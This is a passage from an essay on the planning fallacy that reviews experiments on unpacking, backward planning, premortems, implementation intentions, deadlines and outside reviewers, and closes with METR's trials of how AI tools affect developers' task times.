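Longer forecasts are more accurate only if the original ones were too short. Kruger and Evans always used tasks that people underestimated, so they couldn't tell whether unpacking corrects errors or just makes forecasts bigger. In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues separated these possibilities by asking people to predict their spending, which people tend to underestimate for a whole week but not for a single event. Some people listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the others listed them afterwards.

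| Spending on | Predicted, no list first | Spent | Predicted, list first | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A holiday | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week (last study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| A single event | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

(The figures are average amounts in dollars.)

The weekly predictions became almost perfect on average, but the others became too high. Even the weekly accuracy was partly luck, because in the first study people bought only about half of the items on their lists and unexpected purchases made up the difference. Listing expenses also seemed to make weekend predictions less informative. The correlation between predicted and actual spending was 0.80 without a list and 0.19 with one.

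Unpacking doesn't always lengthen forecasts either. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. The task was always the same, but the question mentioned different parts of it. Students gave shorter estimates when it mentioned adding italics and bold, which are quick, than when it mentioned no parts. They gave longer estimates when it mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow, than when it mentioned italics and bold. In another experiment, students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. They gave longer estimates when the question mentioned the first step, taking off their jogging clothes, than when it mentioned the last, putting on the clothes they had chosen.

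Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, found no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduces the bias. Carney (2023) reports in a poster that unpacking lengthens estimates only when people think of the uncertainty as a matter of chance.

So unpacking is a poor safeguard against a generator that has learned what the evaluator overrates. If the academic listed "check headings, renumber figures, fix typos" under the proofs, the proofs could seem quicker to correct than if she had listed nothing, and she might sincerely believe she was being thorough.

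### Planning backwards

Some project managers recommend planning from the finished project back to the present, one step at a time. This is meant to disrupt people's usual assumption that everything will go smoothly. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested the method in four experiments and, in the last one, also recorded the actual outcomes. They asked 187 people to choose a project they had to finish within two weeks and to plan it backwards, forwards or in any order. Of these, 125 later reported that they had finished.

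| Direction of planning | Forecast | Actual finish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Forwards | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Any order | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

(The forecasts and finishing times are average days before the deadline.)

Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning made forecasts more realistic without a matching change in behaviour. The forecasts of all 187 people support the first part, since those who planned backwards expected to finish later. But among people who finished, those who planned backwards predicted finishing only 0.2 days later than those who planned in any order, and actually finished 0.8 days earlier. Most of the improvement in accuracy over that group therefore came from faster work, if it wasn't chance. More of the improvement over people who planned forwards came from later forecasts. The experiment is good evidence that backward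 planning narrows the gap between forecast and result, but weaker evidence about how.

In this experiment, people who planned backwards didn't list more steps or expect more obstacles than the others, though they felt the exercise had given them more new ideas. Their forecasts may have been slightly better at predicting who would finish early, but the result was borderline.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

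Asking people to think about obstacles has mixed results. Wiese and colleagues cite one set of studies in which people who did this predicted later completion dates, and others in which it made no difference. Newby-Clark and colleagues found that people can write a detailed pessimistic story and then ignore it when making their forecast.

The psychologist Gary Klein recommends an exercise called the premortem. Before a project starts, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has failed badly, and everyone writes down why. A person who asks what might go wrong can answer "not much". The premortem rules out that answer and makes finding flaws a sign of competence instead of disloyalty.

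Klein supports the premortem with experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people give more reasons for an event when told to treat it as certain, though more reasons aren't necessarily better ones. In a more direct test, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. People who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. The plan wasn't their own and nobody carried it out, so the experiment can't show whether their lower confidence was more accurate, and a premortem would make people less confident in an excellent plan too.

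Picturing themselves doing a task as an observer would see them may help people take obstacles seriously. Wiese and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Buehler and others in which people who did this seemed more willing to consider what might delay them.

### Changing the work instead of the forecast

The academic could also make her forecast come true by getting more done. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of the form "when X happens, I will do Y", which he called implementation intentions. The academic might decide that when she has cleared away breakfast on Saturday, she will open the grant application. She then doesn't have to decide when to start, and clearing away breakfast reminds her to do it.

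Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) asked students to write a report on their Christmas Eve within two days of it. About three quarters of the students who had chosen when and where to write it met the deadline, compared with about a third of the others. Koole and van 't Spijker (2000) also measured forecasts, using another writing assignment. Students who planned when and where they would work forecast earlier finishing dates than the others, so this planning made them more optimistic. But it brought forward their actual finishing times by even more, which made their forecasts less biased.

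This complicates the example of the academic whose hour-by-hour timetable reassures her without helping the work. If a timetable gets her to her desk on Saturday morning, she is right to give a higher rating to a plan that includes one, and her only mistake may be about how much it helps. Wiese and colleagues note that asking people for a detailed, concrete plan can make their forecasts more overoptimistic.

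Deadlines set by other people also change behaviour. In the fourth study by Buehler and colleagues, students had either one or two weeks to finish the same hour of work. Those with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1. The shorter deadline also reduced the average forecasting error from 2.7 days to 1.1, but mostly because it limited how far off a forecast could be. As a share of the time available, the errors were similar (16% with one week and 19% with two).

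A deadline works even if the planner never learns to forecast. A student who wrongly expects to finish on Tuesday may still finish by Friday because the work is due then. This could be why so many students who miss their own forecasts do well enough at university. It is also a reason to be careful with the argument that people manage despite flawed evaluators, since teachers and employers help keep their plans on track, while nobody sets the academic a deadline for her weekend proofs.

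### Having someone else check

A reviewer who didn't write the plan and won't carry it out has less reason to avoid unwelcome thoughts about it. Trouche and colleagues also found that people are more likely to reject a bad argument when they think somebody else wrote it. But reviewers make mistakes too. The observers who judged other students' forecasts of the computer assignment expected the students to finish much later than they did.

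Combining the two groups' forecasts might have helped, because they erred in opposite directions. The students expected to take 5.5 days and the observers, on average, expected them to take 8.5. The midpoint is 7.0 days, close to the 6.8 they took. The combined forecast would have been about right on average, but not necessarily for each student, and combining forecasts wouldn't work if the reviewers were as hopeful as the planner.

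How people combine their views may matter. In the studies of group projects that Jarrett describes, discussion made forecasts more optimistic, so the researchers advised teams to collect individual forecasts and pool them without discussing them first. This avoids the optimism that discussion adds but doesn't remove any that the members already had.

Some organisations assign someone to argue against a plan. This makes it easier to criticise the boss's idea, but people may discount objections from someone who is only playing a part. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), someone who really disagreed with a group prompted better thinking than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. The assigned critic sometimes led people to think up more reasons for the view they already held. A reviewer who has real doubts, or who will have to deal with the consequences if the plan goes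 wrong, is probably better.

The academic could ask a colleague to look at her timetable every Friday. This would protect her only if she accepted the colleague's answer and didn't gradually learn which timetables the colleague approves. If she did learn this, she could exploit the colleague's judgement as well as her own.

### Why experience doesn't cure the error

People plan every day, but they seldom get the quick, repeated feedback that weather forecasters get, which may be why they still need these techniques. A student writes one honours thesis, for example, and the next long project may come years later and be a different kind of work.

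Planners may also lose track of what they predicted. A student who expected to finish a project on Tuesday may change her forecast to Wednesday by Monday night, and to Thursday by Wednesday. If she finishes on Thursday, her latest forecast was right, and she may not count the project as late. Friesdorf mentions such revisions as a reason people might remember deadlines better than their own forecasts.

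When people do notice they were late, they often explain it away. After the computer assignment, students said why they had or hadn't met their forecasts and rated the cause on a seven-point scale. Those who finished late rated the cause as more temporary than those who finished on time (4.5 and 3.0), and more specific to that type of assignment (4.2 and 3.1). They didn't clearly put more blame on other people or circumstances. So a student may admit the delay was her own fault and still think it won't happen again.

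Some of these explanations may be right, since a student who had flu last week probably won't have it next week. The mistake is to forget that something else will come up.

Faulty memory seems less important for projects like these than for short tasks. Friesdorf compared how late people remembered finishing past projects with how late they finished the current one, and mostly found no clear difference. That comparison used only one project per person, and nobody had recorded how the earlier ones went.

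A 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests that people can misjudge how long their work takes even when they do many short tasks and time each one, so slow feedback isn't the whole problem. METR recruited 16 experienced software developers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The tasks took about two hours on average, and METR decided at random for each one whether the developer could use AI tools. Before starting, the developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought the tools had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer on average when they could use the tools.

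Experts in economics and machine learning, who had no tasks to do, expected the tools to save even more time (39% and 38%) than the developers did, so the developers weren't necessarily flattering themselves. This also isn't the planning fallacy in the narrow sense, because the developers had no record showing that AI had slowed them down before. But it does show that people can finish many tasks and still not learn what helped. Each developer did each task only once, with or without AI, and the tasks differed so much that a slow one could simply have been hard. The tools may also have made the work feel easier, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

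The slowdown itself applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR began a second experiment later that year, and in February 2026 it estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new ones. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real time savings were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

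The academic has the same difficulty with her timetable, because she can't spend the same weekend both with and without one. She could toss a coin each Friday to decide whether to draw up a timetable, and count the finished jobs on Monday. If she felt more confident on the weekends with a timetable but got no more done, she would have good evidence that timetables make her overconfident. She still wouldn't know whether she had come to rely on them because of that added confidence.
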